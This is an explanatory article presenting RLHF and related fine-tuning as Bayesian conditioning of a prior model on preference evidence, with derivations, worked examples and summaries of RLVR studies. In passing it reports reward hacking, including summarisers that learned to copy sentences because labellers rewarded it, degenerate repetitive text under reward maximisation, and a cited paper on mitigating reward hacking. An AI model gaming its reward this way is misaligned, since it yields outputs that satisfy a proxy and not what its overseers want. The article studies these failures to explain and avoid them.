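# Aligning language models as Bayesian conditioning on human preferences

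## Language models, preference data and Bayes' rule

Aligning a language model means changing it so that its outputs fit what people want. Developers usually start with a model trained to predict text, ask people which of its outputs are better, and adjust the model to produce more of the preferred kind. One way to describe this process is with Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief given evidence. The original model is the prior, a probability distribution over texts. The preference data are the evidence, and the aligned model is the posterior, which is the prior reweighted by that evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes alignment this way, though most of the mathematics is older and comes from control theory.

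### Probability distributions over texts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, and it does so piece by piece. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any run of tokens, the model then gives a probability to each token that might come next. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text x:

π(x) = π(x₁) · π(x₂ | x₁) · π(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

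Here x₁ is the first token and the bar means "given". Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 as the opening word, "cat" 0.01 after "The", and "slept" 0.02 after "The cat". The text "The cat slept" then has probability 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02, or one in a hundred thousand. Whole texts nearly always have tiny probabilities like this, so it is more useful to compare two texts by the ratio of their probabilities.

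To generate text, the software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. It answers a prompt the same way, with the prompt as the fixed opening of the text, so even ordinary prompting conditions the distribution on the prompt.

Pretraining fits the distribution to a large body of text by adjusting the model's parameters to make −log π(x) small on average over that text. The logarithm turns the product above into a sum, so each token adds its own term. A token that the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one that it gave probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The resulting model, trained only to predict text, is called a base model.

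A language model that predicts Internet text well also reproduces its faults, which are not errors by the standard of pretraining. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), lists insults and threats, private addresses and passwords copied from the training data, falsehoods, and viewpoints that are over-represented online.

### KL divergence

Several steps of the argument need a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

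KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

The sum runs over all texts. The KL divergence is the average, over texts drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio of the text's probability under p to its probability under q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The order of the two distributions matters. Take a question with only two possible replies. Let p give each reply probability 0.5, and let q give them 0.99 and 0.01. Then

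KL(p, q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

KL(q, p) = 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

KL(p, q) is larger because half the draws from p are a reply that is nearly impossible under q. If q gave that reply probability zero, KL(p, q) would be infinite, while KL(q, p) would only rise to 0.69.

When a model is trained to match a posterior, the forward KL is KL(posterior, model), which penalises giving low probability to replies that are likely under the posterior. The reverse KL is KL(model, posterior), which penalises producing replies that are unlikely under the posterior. A model that gives one of two equally good replies almost all the time therefore has a high forward KL but only a moderate reverse KL. Pretraining minimises a forward KL, with the collected text in place of the posterior. Korbak and colleagues point out that fitting a model to a training set amounts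 to minimising the divergence from the distribution of that set to the model.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its outputs with a number called the reward and making high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model of human judgements produces the score. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied RLHF to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Their procedure included most of the steps that later became standard.

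Alignment normally starts with supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on a small set of texts that show the desired behaviour. Korbak cites Zhou and colleagues, who found that about 1,000 prompts with good responses were enough to compete with RLHF in human evaluations. The fine-tuned model is the starting point for later training, and a frozen copy of it, called the reference model, is used to measure how far that training moves the model. The reference model serves as the prior, written π0.

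Developers next collect comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four continuations of a passage and asked for the best one, because people in early trials had struggled to give consistent numerical grades. Many later projects use two options. The choices were still noisy. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way comparisons, where guessing would give 25% agreement. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on the sentiment of story continuations and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts.

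A reward model turns the comparisons into a score r(x) for any text. For pairs, the standard assumption ties the scores to the choices like this:

P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x₁) − r(x₂))))

Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of choices favour the higher-scoring text, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding ten points to every text's score would not change them. Ziegler and colleagues therefore normalised the scores to have mean zero and variance one on the original model's outputs.

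The last step changes the language model itself. Training seeks the model π that maximises

(average of r(x) over texts drawn from π) − β · KL(π, π0)

where the number β sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best possible model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, a failure that Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. In practice the software subtracts β log(π(x)/π0(x)) from the reward of each sampled text. A text that the tuned model produces a hundred times as often as the reference model thus loses 4.6β points. Because the average runs over the tuned model's own outputs, the penalty is heavy for writing what the reference model would almost never write and much lighter for dropping things it would have written. In the two-reply example, a model that narrows an even split to 99–1 pays 0.64β. One that broadens 99–1 to an even split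 pays 1.61β.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It rewards variety and keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. In their story task, labellers judged only style, so the penalty also served to keep the text coherent by holding the model close to the reference model. They adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. At 10 nats, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as probable under the tuned model as under the original, which is a factor of about 1.5 per token over 24 tokens.

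With 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. The summarisation models, trained on 60,000 comparisons, mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, yet labellers preferred their summaries to ones that people had written. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The reward model had learned the labellers' choices, which were not quite what the researchers had wanted to measure.

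### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some evidence E is in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is the likelihood, or the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(H | E) is the posterior. Suppose a pottery fires its mugs in three kilns of unequal size and quality, and someone picks up a cracked mug and wants to know which kiln it came from.

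| Kiln | Share of all mugs (prior) | Share of its mugs that crack (likelihood) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 0.07 | 44% |
| B | 25% | 20% | 0.05 | 31% |
| C | 5% | 80% | 0.04 | 25% |

The products add up to 0.16, the share of all mugs that are cracked. Dividing each product by 0.16 makes the posterior probabilities sum to one, so 0.16 is called the normalising constant, written Z. Kiln C is now five times as probable as before but still less probable than kiln A, because so few mugs come from it. A fourth kiln that fired no mugs would keep a probability of zero however often its mugs might crack.

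Three properties of this calculation carry over to language models. Halving every crack rate would not change the posterior, because the factor cancels in the division, so the evidence can be expressed as any positive weights, not only as probabilities. If the likelihoods are all one or zero, as with a test that each candidate passes or fails, the rule gives the failures zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Evidence can also be applied one piece at a time. If a second mug from the same kiln is cracked, the posterior in the table becomes the new prior, and the same calculation raises the probability of kiln C to 65%.

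For language models, texts replace kilns, the reference model supplies the prior, and the exponentiated reward exp(r(x)/β) replaces the crack rate. The table has only three rows, but there are far too many possible texts to list, so no one can compute Z by adding up the terms.

### Origins of the idea

Control theorists multiplied a prior by an exponentiated score well before anyone applied this pattern to text. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Todorov studied systems that move at random from state to state. A controller may alter the probabilities of the moves, at a cost equal to the KL divergence between the altered and the original probabilities. He showed that the best altered probability of moving to a state is the original probability times exp(−v), rescaled to sum to one, where v is the lowest expected total cost from that state onwards. His interest was computational,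 since this form turns a hard optimisation into a linear equation. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009), Kappen, Gómez and Opper rewrote Todorov's problems as the minimisation of a KL divergence, so that finding the best control became a problem of probabilistic inference.

Levine's (2018) tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, brought this line of work together. It adds an artificial yes-or-no variable, "this step was optimal", to each step and sets the probability of "yes" to exp(reward). Conditioning on "yes" at every step makes the probability of each sequence of events proportional to its original probability times the exponential of its total reward. (The reward cannot be positive if exp(reward) is to be a probability, but a bounded reward can be shifted down by a constant, which cancels.) Levine also warned that where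 the world itself is random, conditioning on success assumes good luck as well as good choices, so the resulting policy takes excessive risks. This problem doesn't arise when a model writes a single text, because the next state is just the text so far plus the chosen token.

Not everyone accepted the framing for reinforcement learning in general. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) identifies what it calls a clear and simple shortcoming in Levine's approach, and offers a modified method, K-learning, as a principled treatment of the statistical problem of learning to control an unknown system. The objection probably has less force for the last step of RLHF, where the reward model is fixed and the mechanics of writing are fully known. But there is still uncertainty about what people want, which a single fixed score leaves out.

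In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues brought KL control to models that generate sequences. They trained a neural network to predict the next note of a melody and froze a copy, which they called the prior policy. They then trained a second network to follow rules of music theory, with a penalty for diverging from the copy. Listeners rated the new melodies as more pleasing. The same method, applied to chemical formulas, raised the share of valid molecules. Ziegler and colleagues then replaced hand-written rules with human comparisons. They also stated the optimal distribution, without deriving it, and compared their results with it in a test with a known reward. Their standard training run of two million continuations fell well short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap.

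In that work the target distribution was a by-product of the objective. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, specified the target first. Their method starts from requirements, for example that every text be about sports and that half of the texts mention a female character. Among all distributions that meet the requirements, they chose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model, which is unique by an earlier theorem of Csiszár and Shields. They then trained a model to approximate it. The requirement that half of the texts mention a female character applies to the outputs as a whole, so a score for individual texts cannot express it directly.

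Korbak, Perez and Buckley combined these ideas in 2022, claiming explicitly that fine-tuning a language model on preferences is Bayesian inference. They claimed that RLHF does this by variational inference, which approximates a posterior with the closest distribution one can represent. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) reproduces their proof for AI agents whose weights are inaccessible.

In his thesis, Korbak extended the claim from RLHF to alignment in general. In his view, prompting, supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and the use of preference labels during pretraining are all ways of conditioning on evidence about what people want, with the posterior from each step serving as the prior for the next. He distinguished this from a stronger claim, which he traced to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), that the models developers get from RLHF are best understood as conditioned versions of the original.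 The equivalence proof does not settle the stronger claim, because it describes the optimum of the training objective rather than the point where a real training run stops.

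## How a reward and a KL penalty define a posterior

The last step of RLHF looks for the model with the highest average reward after subtracting a KL penalty. Exactly one distribution maximises this objective. It is the prior reweighted by the exponentiated reward:

π*(x) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(x) exp(r(x)/β)

The penalty is essential to this result, because the reward alone does not define a useful distribution.

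### Maximising reward alone

E_q[r(x)] is the average reward of texts drawn from a distribution q. If one text scores higher than all others, the model that maximises this average produces only that text. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse would be optimal even if training explored every possible text and the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

Often many texts share the highest reward. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with a reward of 1 for any text that contained a chosen word and 0 for any other text. One of the words was "Paris", which appears in about one in 2,000 of GPT-2's own texts. A model could earn the full reward by writing only texts that contain "Paris", in the same relative proportions as GPT-2. Training with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, instead produced a model that repeated "Paris" with very little variety. Repeating the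 word earns no extra reward, but a model that is likely to write "Paris" at every step is almost certain to write it at least once, which is probably why training produced this behavior.

In another test, the reward came from a classifier for very positive text, and REINFORCE produced strings such as "High quality performance high quality performance product". Across 17 such experiments, REINFORCE reached the maximum reward early, but its models ended up very far from GPT-2 and produced very repetitive text.

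Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, attributes the problem to ties between models. With a yes-or-no reward, every model that produces only passing texts gets the same score, whether it repeats one text or keeps the full variety. Which of these models training produces therefore depends on the details of the training.

### Deriving the posterior

To use Bayes' rule, one needs a likelihood. Korbak obtains it from the artificial yes-or-no variable in Levine's tutorial, which he applies to whole texts instead of single steps:

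p(O = 1 | x) = exp(r(x))

For texts, O = 1 is easier to read as "acceptable" than as "optimal", the usual term in the literature. For example, if r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a text x is inoffensive, then exp(r(x)) is that probability.

This reading requires rewards of zero or less, because no probability exceeds one, but real reward models produce both positive and negative scores. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) subtracts the highest possible reward from every score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes another option, which is to treat the exponentiated reward as a positive weight instead of a probability. Neither choice changes the posterior. If the reward model was trained on pairwise comparisons, the ratio of two weights, exp(r(x₁) − r(x₂)), is the predicted odds that a labeller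 prefers x₁ to x₂.

Now suppose that the prior produces a text and someone finds it acceptable. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was the text x is

p(x | O = 1) = π0(x) exp(r(x)) / Z

This is the posterior for β = 1. Z is the probability that a text from the prior is acceptable.

Variational inference works with a bound on Z instead of Z itself. Take any distribution q that one can represent, such as a neural network, and multiply and divide each term of the sum by q(x):

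log Z = log Σ q(x) · [π0(x) exp(r(x)) / q(x)]

≥ Σ q(x) · log[π0(x) exp(r(x)) / q(x)]

= E_q[r(x)] − KL(q, π0)

The second line uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The last line is the RLHF objective with β = 1. Statisticians call this objective an evidence lower bound because it never exceeds log p(O = 1), the log-probability of the evidence.

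A direct calculation covers every β and also gives the size of the gap. Call the objective J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q, π0), and put the formula for π* into the divergence between q and the posterior:

KL(q, π*) = E_q[log q(x) − log π0(x) − r(x)/β + log Z]

= KL(q, π0) − E_q[r(x)]/β + log Z

= log Z − J(q)/β

Rearranging gives

J(q) = β [log Z − KL(q, π*)]

Z does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals π*. The posterior is therefore the only distribution with the highest J, which is β log Z. Any other model has a J lower by β times its reverse KL from the posterior. If no network can represent π* exactly, the network with the highest J is still the one with the smallest reverse KL. Dymetman states the one condition the proof needs, which is that the rewards have an upper bound. Without one, Z could be infinite.

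The penalty KL(q, π0) measures how far the model q has moved from the prior π0, while KL(q, π*) measures how far it still is from the posterior π*. Training reduces this second divergence without computing it.

### A worked example and the meaning of β

Suppose a model can give only four replies to a question, and each has a known probability of being acceptable. The reward for each reply is the logarithm of that probability.

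| Reply | Prior | Probability acceptable | Posterior, β = 1 | Posterior, β = 0.1 | Posterior, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 13.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 30% | 50% | 41.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 15% | 80% | 32.9% | 47.6% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 5% | 90% | 12.3% | 51.5% | 100.0% |

At β = 1, the products of prior and acceptability are 0.05, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.045. They sum to Z = 0.365, and dividing each product by Z gives the posterior. Replies sampled from the prior are acceptable 36.5% of the time, compared with 59% for replies sampled from this posterior.

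The example also confirms the formula for J. At β = 1, the maximum of J is log 0.365, or −1.01. Leaving the model unchanged gives −1.40, and always giving reply 4 gives −3.10. These values fall below the maximum by 0.39 and 2.09, which are the reverse KLs of the two models from the posterior.

A smaller β strengthens the update because exp(r(x)/β) equals exp(r(x)) raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, the evidence counts ten times, as if ten independent judges had each accepted the reply. Reply 4 is only slightly more acceptable than reply 3, 0.9 against 0.8, and the prior favours reply 3 by three to one. At β = 1, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.8 is too small to offset that prior, but at β = 0.1 it is raised to the tenth power and becomes a factor of 3.2, which puts reply 4 ahead. At β = 2, the evidence would count half as much as at β = 1.

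Statisticians call this tempering. The result is ordinary conditioning on "this text is acceptable" only if β = 1 and exp(r(x)) is the probability of acceptance. For other values of β, one can still call the result a posterior by including β in the likelihood, as *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) does, but then someone has to choose how much weight to give the evidence. Halving β has the same effect on the posterior as doubling every reward, and the reward scale of a trained model is partly set by convention. Korbak concedes that β has no clear meaning in this setting.

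As β approaches zero, the penalty loses its influence and the objective's maximum, β log Z, approaches the highest reward. A model that always gives reply 4 scores only 0.07 below the maximum at β = 0.1, compared with 2.09 below it at β = 1. So when β is small, a model that has lost nearly all its variety can score almost as well as the exact posterior.

The posterior gives the probability that an acceptable reply drawn from the prior is a particular reply, not the probability that this reply is the best one. In the table, reply 4 is certainly the best, yet its posterior probability at β = 1 is only 12.3%. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) makes a related objection to the "optimality" variable, arguing that exponentiated rewards do not support valid inferences about which actions are optimal and that the resulting posteriors can be arbitrarily poor. The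 objection doesn't change the algebra for language models, but it is a good reason to avoid the word "optimal" for O.

### Yes-or-no rewards and the filtered model

Many tests have only two outcomes: a program passes its unit tests or fails them. Let r(x) be 1 for a text that passes and 0 for one that fails. The posterior then multiplies the weight of every passing text by the same factor, e^(1/β), and leaves the weight of every failing text alone. The relative probabilities of the passing texts never change. Only their total share does. If a fraction A of the prior's texts pass, the share under the posterior is

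A e^(1/β) / (A e^(1/β) + 1 − A)

In the "Paris" example, A is 0.0005. The share of texts that mention Paris is 0.14% at β = 1, 7% at β = 0.2, 92% at β = 0.1 and over 99.999% at β = 0.05. Because β is hard to interpret, Dymetman suggests that developers choose the pass rate they want and calculate β from it. A pass rate of 99% for "Paris" requires a β of about 0.08.

The limit as β approaches zero is the filtered model, which gives each passing text probability π0(x)/A and each failing text probability zero. For "Paris", every passing text becomes 2,000 times as probable, and the model's KL divergence from the prior is log 2,000, or 7.6 nats. Dymetman proves that the filtered model is closer to the prior than any other distribution that produces only passing texts. All these distributions earn the same reward, so the KL penalty favors the filtered model among them for any β above zero. With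 graded rewards, the limit keeps only the highest-scoring texts, which in the table means reply 4.

He also shows that the forward KL, KL(filtered model, posterior), goes to zero as β shrinks, but the reverse KL, KL(posterior, filtered model), is infinite for every positive β. This is because the posterior still gives failing texts a little probability and the filtered model gives them none. An ordinary language model also gives every text some probability, so its reverse KL from the filtered model is always infinite and can't be used as a training objective. The forward KL stays finite, so developers can minimize it to train a model toward the filtered model directly.

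Khalifa and colleagues wrote the filtered model without β: π*(x) = π0(x) b(x) / Z, where b(x) is 1 if the text meets the requirement and 0 otherwise. Korbak gives the example of a chatbot that must never curse, but his thesis misprints the indicator as b(x) = 1 for texts that contain a curse, which would define a chatbot that curses in every reply.

### Defining the target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues divide alignment into two tasks, which they name using terms from probabilistic programming. Modelling is defining the target distribution, and inference is producing texts from that distribution or something close to it. A formula for π* completes the modelling. It can be used to calculate how much more probable one text is than another, because Z cancels from the ratio, but it does not provide a way to draw a text. For inference, some methods train a network to approximate the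 posterior, and others leave the network unchanged and alter how texts are sampled from it.

The division separates a target's failure to capture what people want from a model's failure to match its target. The summarisers of Ziegler and colleagues, which mostly copied sentences from the source, show the first kind of failure. The reward favoured copying, so a model that matched the target more closely would probably have copied too.

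In a second project, Khalifa and colleagues worked with a version of GPT-2 that wrote biographies, only about 7% of them about women. They defined a target in which the share was 50% and trained a model to match it, but the trained model reached about 36%. Closing the remaining gap would have taken a better training method or more training, not more information about preferences, because nothing was wrong with the target.

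Another of their experiments shows how much the second task matters. When they required texts to be very positive, they used the target's own formula, π0(x)b(x), as a reward and maximised its average. The resulting model wrote "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" in all 10,000 samples. The average of any fixed score is highest when a model always produces the top-scoring text, which here was the most probable text under the target. Their training method started from the same formula but tried to match the whole distribution, and its samples were varied.

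In principle, developers could find out which failure they face before training by using a slow but accurate sampling method to draw a few texts from the target. If people dislike those texts, the target needs to change, and better training won't fix the problem.

### Whether a distribution is the right goal

Korbak and colleagues go beyond the derivation and conclude that reinforcement learning is not an adequate framework for fine-tuning language models. They note that reward maximisation without a KL term degenerates, while the method of Khalifa and colleagues, which matches a target distribution without maximising reward, works well. They infer that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution. The identity for J is not enough to establish this, since J is both a penalised reward and a measure of closeness to the posterior. Their conclusion depends largely on the claim that people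 would not want a model to produce only the best text, even if the reward were perfect.

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work that established RLHF, disputed this claim in a public discussion of the paper. He found the separation of modelling from inference valuable. But he argued that the best action is not random, so training should often aim for a model that always gives the output that looks best. He thought developers who want variety should build it into the reward. For instance, when a model makes several attempts at a problem, they could reward each attempt for solving it given that the earlier ones failed. He saw no particular reason why staying close to web text would be a good way to get ten usefully different outputs. He regarded the KL penalty mainly as a training aid that keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

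Evan Hubinger, first author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, replied that it was very important that RLHF produce a conditioned version of the original model. He argued that people may never be able to give good feedback on a task as complex as telling the truth, and that staying close to existing data would then limit the damage from bad feedback. He added that if the goal is to predict the world well, staying close to the data is a principled aim, and the feedback only selects one conditional distribution of the predictor.

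Korbak defended the prior on similar grounds. He argued that no one can be certain of having the right reward function, and that the text people write already contains much information about their preferences. A reward model then has to be accurate only for texts similar to what people write. He granted that the answer may depend on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts.

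These responses are better arguments for using the prior than for choosing at random. If a reward is unreliable and the prior holds extra information about quality, someone who needs one reply should weigh both and take the best candidate, because sampling from the posterior would add nothing. In the four-reply example, where the acceptability figures are reliable, always giving reply 4 succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 59% for sampling at β = 1. Christiano's view seems right for tasks like this, where the user needs a single answer and the score is reliable.

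Korbak partly concedes the point for translation and summarisation, where users may care only about the best output. But he notes that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor. In question answering, for example, developers can sample many solutions and keep the most common answer, so the spread is useful even though the user sees only one reply.

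When a model has to predict or simulate something, the goal is to match a distribution. A model that simulates customers, for example, should produce the rare furious complaint about as often as real customers do, rather than always writing the most typical message. Hubinger's argument is strongest in this case. Christiano acknowledged that variety also helps when software samples several attempts independently.

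When people want variety for its own sake, the KL term can preserve it, and so can a reward that scores several texts together rather than each one alone. However, the KL term preserves the prior's mix, which may not be the mix people want. If the reward is unrelated to gender, still only 7% of the biographies sampled from the biography model's posterior are about women. Khalifa and colleagues had to specify a different share themselves.

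## What serves as the prior

When two texts have the same reward, their relative probabilities are the same in the posterior as in the prior, so the choice of reference model, which serves as the prior, matters a good deal. RLHF usually uses a supervised fine-tuned model. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this model already encodes fluency, instruction-following and a distribution over reasonable responses. The prior is therefore the result of an earlier update on demonstrations of good behaviour.

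The earlier update, supervised fine-tuning, fits Bayes' rule only loosely. One can write the fine-tuned model as the base model times a weight for each text, but this is true of any two models that give every text some probability. It also has no fixed reward, and how far it moves the model depends on settings such as the number of passes through the demonstrations.

Training for mathematics and programming often uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. Some developers skip the demonstrations and apply RLVR directly to the base model, which then serves as the prior. Others drop the KL penalty because, as Dymetman reports, they consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Their objective contains no prior, and the original model affects the result only as the starting point for training.

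### Updating in layers

Korbak compares alignment techniques to the layers of a wedding cake, each resting on the one below. His reason is that developers never have complete information about what people want, and they gather much of what they have by testing partly aligned models, for example by trying to provoke bad outputs. The evidence therefore arrives in stages, and what developers learn at each stage depends on the model that the earlier evidence produced.

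When every layer is a round of RLHF, the layering has an exact formula. Let the first round use the reward r₁ and the penalty weight β₁, and let the second round take the resulting model as its reference. Leaving out the normalising constants, with ∝ for "proportional to":

π₁(x) ∝ π0(x) exp(r₁(x)/β₁)

π₂(x) ∝ π₁(x) exp(r₂(x)/β₂) ∝ π0(x) exp(r₁(x)/β₁ + r₂(x)/β₂)

After k rounds, the exponent is the sum of the terms rᵢ(x)/βᵢ. The order of the rounds does not matter, and the original prior remains as a factor however many rounds follow.

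If every round uses the same reward and the same β, the exponent after k rounds is k·r(x)/β, the same as for a single round at β/k. In the earlier example with four replies, ten rounds at β = 1 would produce the column for β = 0.1 and raise reply 4 from 5% to 51.5%, but they would count the same evidence ten times. Repeating the round is a proper Bayesian update only if each round brings new information about preferences.

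A reference reset replaces the reference with the latest model. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats the choice of reference as a way to control regularisation. A fixed reference keeps the search near the original model, while one that changes at every iteration limits only the size of each step, so the model can keep moving away from the original as long as that raises the reward. The formula gives the same result, since β/k approaches zero as the number of rounds k grows.

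The equality holds only if training solves each round exactly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives and tests it. Resets and a lower β gave equivalent scores on the reward model, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. Both procedures have the same optimum under the formula, so the difference must come from the path that training takes.

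### What the prior is a belief about

In the pottery example, the 70% for kiln A was a belief about where a mug came from. The prior over texts is the same kind of belief. It gives the probability that a source, the reference model, will produce a given text. Pretraining fits these probabilities to texts people have written, so they reflect which texts occur, regardless of whether those texts are good or true.

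Suppose a base model, asked for the capital of Australia, names Sydney 60% of the time and Canberra 40%. These figures reflect how often text of this kind contains each answer, not degrees of confidence about Australia. If the labellers don't know the answer and score both replies equally, the posterior stays at 60–40 for every β. If they favour Canberra by three to one, the posterior at β = 1 gives it a probability of two thirds.

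For many questions, the most common answer is also the correct one. But the prior does not represent truth separately from frequency, so when the most common answer is wrong, the correction has to come from the evidence. A fine-tuned reference model has the same limitation, though its probabilities also reflect how people wrote the demonstrations.

### How far evidence can move the prior

For two responses A and B, the normalising constant cancels and leaves a simple rule for the odds:

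π*(A)/π*(B) = π0(A)/π0(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If A starts out a million times less likely than B, its reward must exceed B's by β · log(1,000,000), or about 13.8β, for the two to become equally likely. Making A another ten times less likely adds only about 2.3β to that gap.

At β = 1, the required gap of 13.8β means that labellers would pick A about a million times for each time they picked B, which no real set of comparisons could establish. At β = 0.1, the required gap is only 1.38, which corresponds to labellers picking A 80% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning reduces the gap that RLHF has to supply. If demonstrations raise the odds of a kind of reply from 1:1000 to 1:1, the required gap falls by 6.9β.

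With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, the gap cannot exceed 1. Raising the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to one half then requires a β of about 0.07. Developers can easily go lower. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried a KL coefficient of 0.001 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Used as β in the formula, this value multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 435 digits. Sampling from the exact posterior would then give correct answers to practically every problem on which the original model had a non-negligible chance of success.

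Almost no answer is impossible under the posterior, because only a probability of exactly zero would rule one out permanently. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that the function language models normally use to compute token probabilities never returns zero. Yue and colleagues similarly concede that even typing random tokens would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts.

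Training, however, can reinforce only the responses it samples. Suppose a run makes 100 passes through its problems and samples eight responses to each problem every time. If one response in a thousand is correct, the chance of sampling at least one success on that problem is 55%. If one in a million is correct, the chance is 0.08%. When all the responses fail, they all score zero and the reward doesn't favor any of them, so training may never produce a correct answer that is nearly certain under the posterior. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the main obstacle for standard RLVR as the lack of a learning signal on the problems that most need new patterns of reasoning.

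### Whether training adds new abilities

Yue and colleagues tested how far RLVR extends a model's abilities beyond those of its base model, mainly using open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The RLVR models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The trend was the same in programming and visual reasoning. In a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly everything the trained model solved. They concluded that the abilities of current RLVR models remain bounded by those of their base models.

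A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The programming results also count against lucky guessing, because a program rarely passes all its tests by accident. But the hand checks covered only a few dozen problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, and on this measure it finds gains from RLVR at every k.

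That result challenges the claim that RLVR narrows what a model can solve, but it doesn't show that RLVR creates new abilities. The exact posterior multiplies the probability of every correct response to a problem by the same factor, so it would also increase the number of sound solutions at every k.

Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k cannot fall for any k under exact reweighting and direct sampling. The losses that Yue and colleagues found at large k therefore come from training that either missed the posterior or was not designed to reach it, not from a limit set by the prior. Their comparison of six algorithms is an example of the second case, because it used no KL penalty. Only the shortage of newly solved problems is relevant to the prior's limit.

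The best-known counter-evidence is ProRL, a 2025 project whose developers claimed to expand reasoning boundaries through prolonged reinforcement learning. According to Wu and colleagues, they started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, kept a KL penalty and reset the reference periodically. Wu's team, which included four ProRL authors, retested the models with far more attempts per question, 8,192 in mathematics and 2,048 in other subjects. Out of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the original model never solved, and failed on 175 that the original had solved at least once. Losses exceeded gains for all eight trained models the team examined, although for some, such as a 14-billion-parameter model that gained 16 questions and lost 23, the difference was small enough to be chance.

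On the puzzles of a collection called Reasoning Gym, some of which ProRL had trained on, they went up to 16,384 attempts:

| Puzzle | Original, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Most attempts | Original, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.0% | 18.0% | 8,192 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Colouring a graph with 20 vertices | 0.0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100.0% |
| Boxnet (moving boxes to targets) | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
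| Counting legs | 4.0% | 28.0% | 1,024 | 40.0% | 30.0% |

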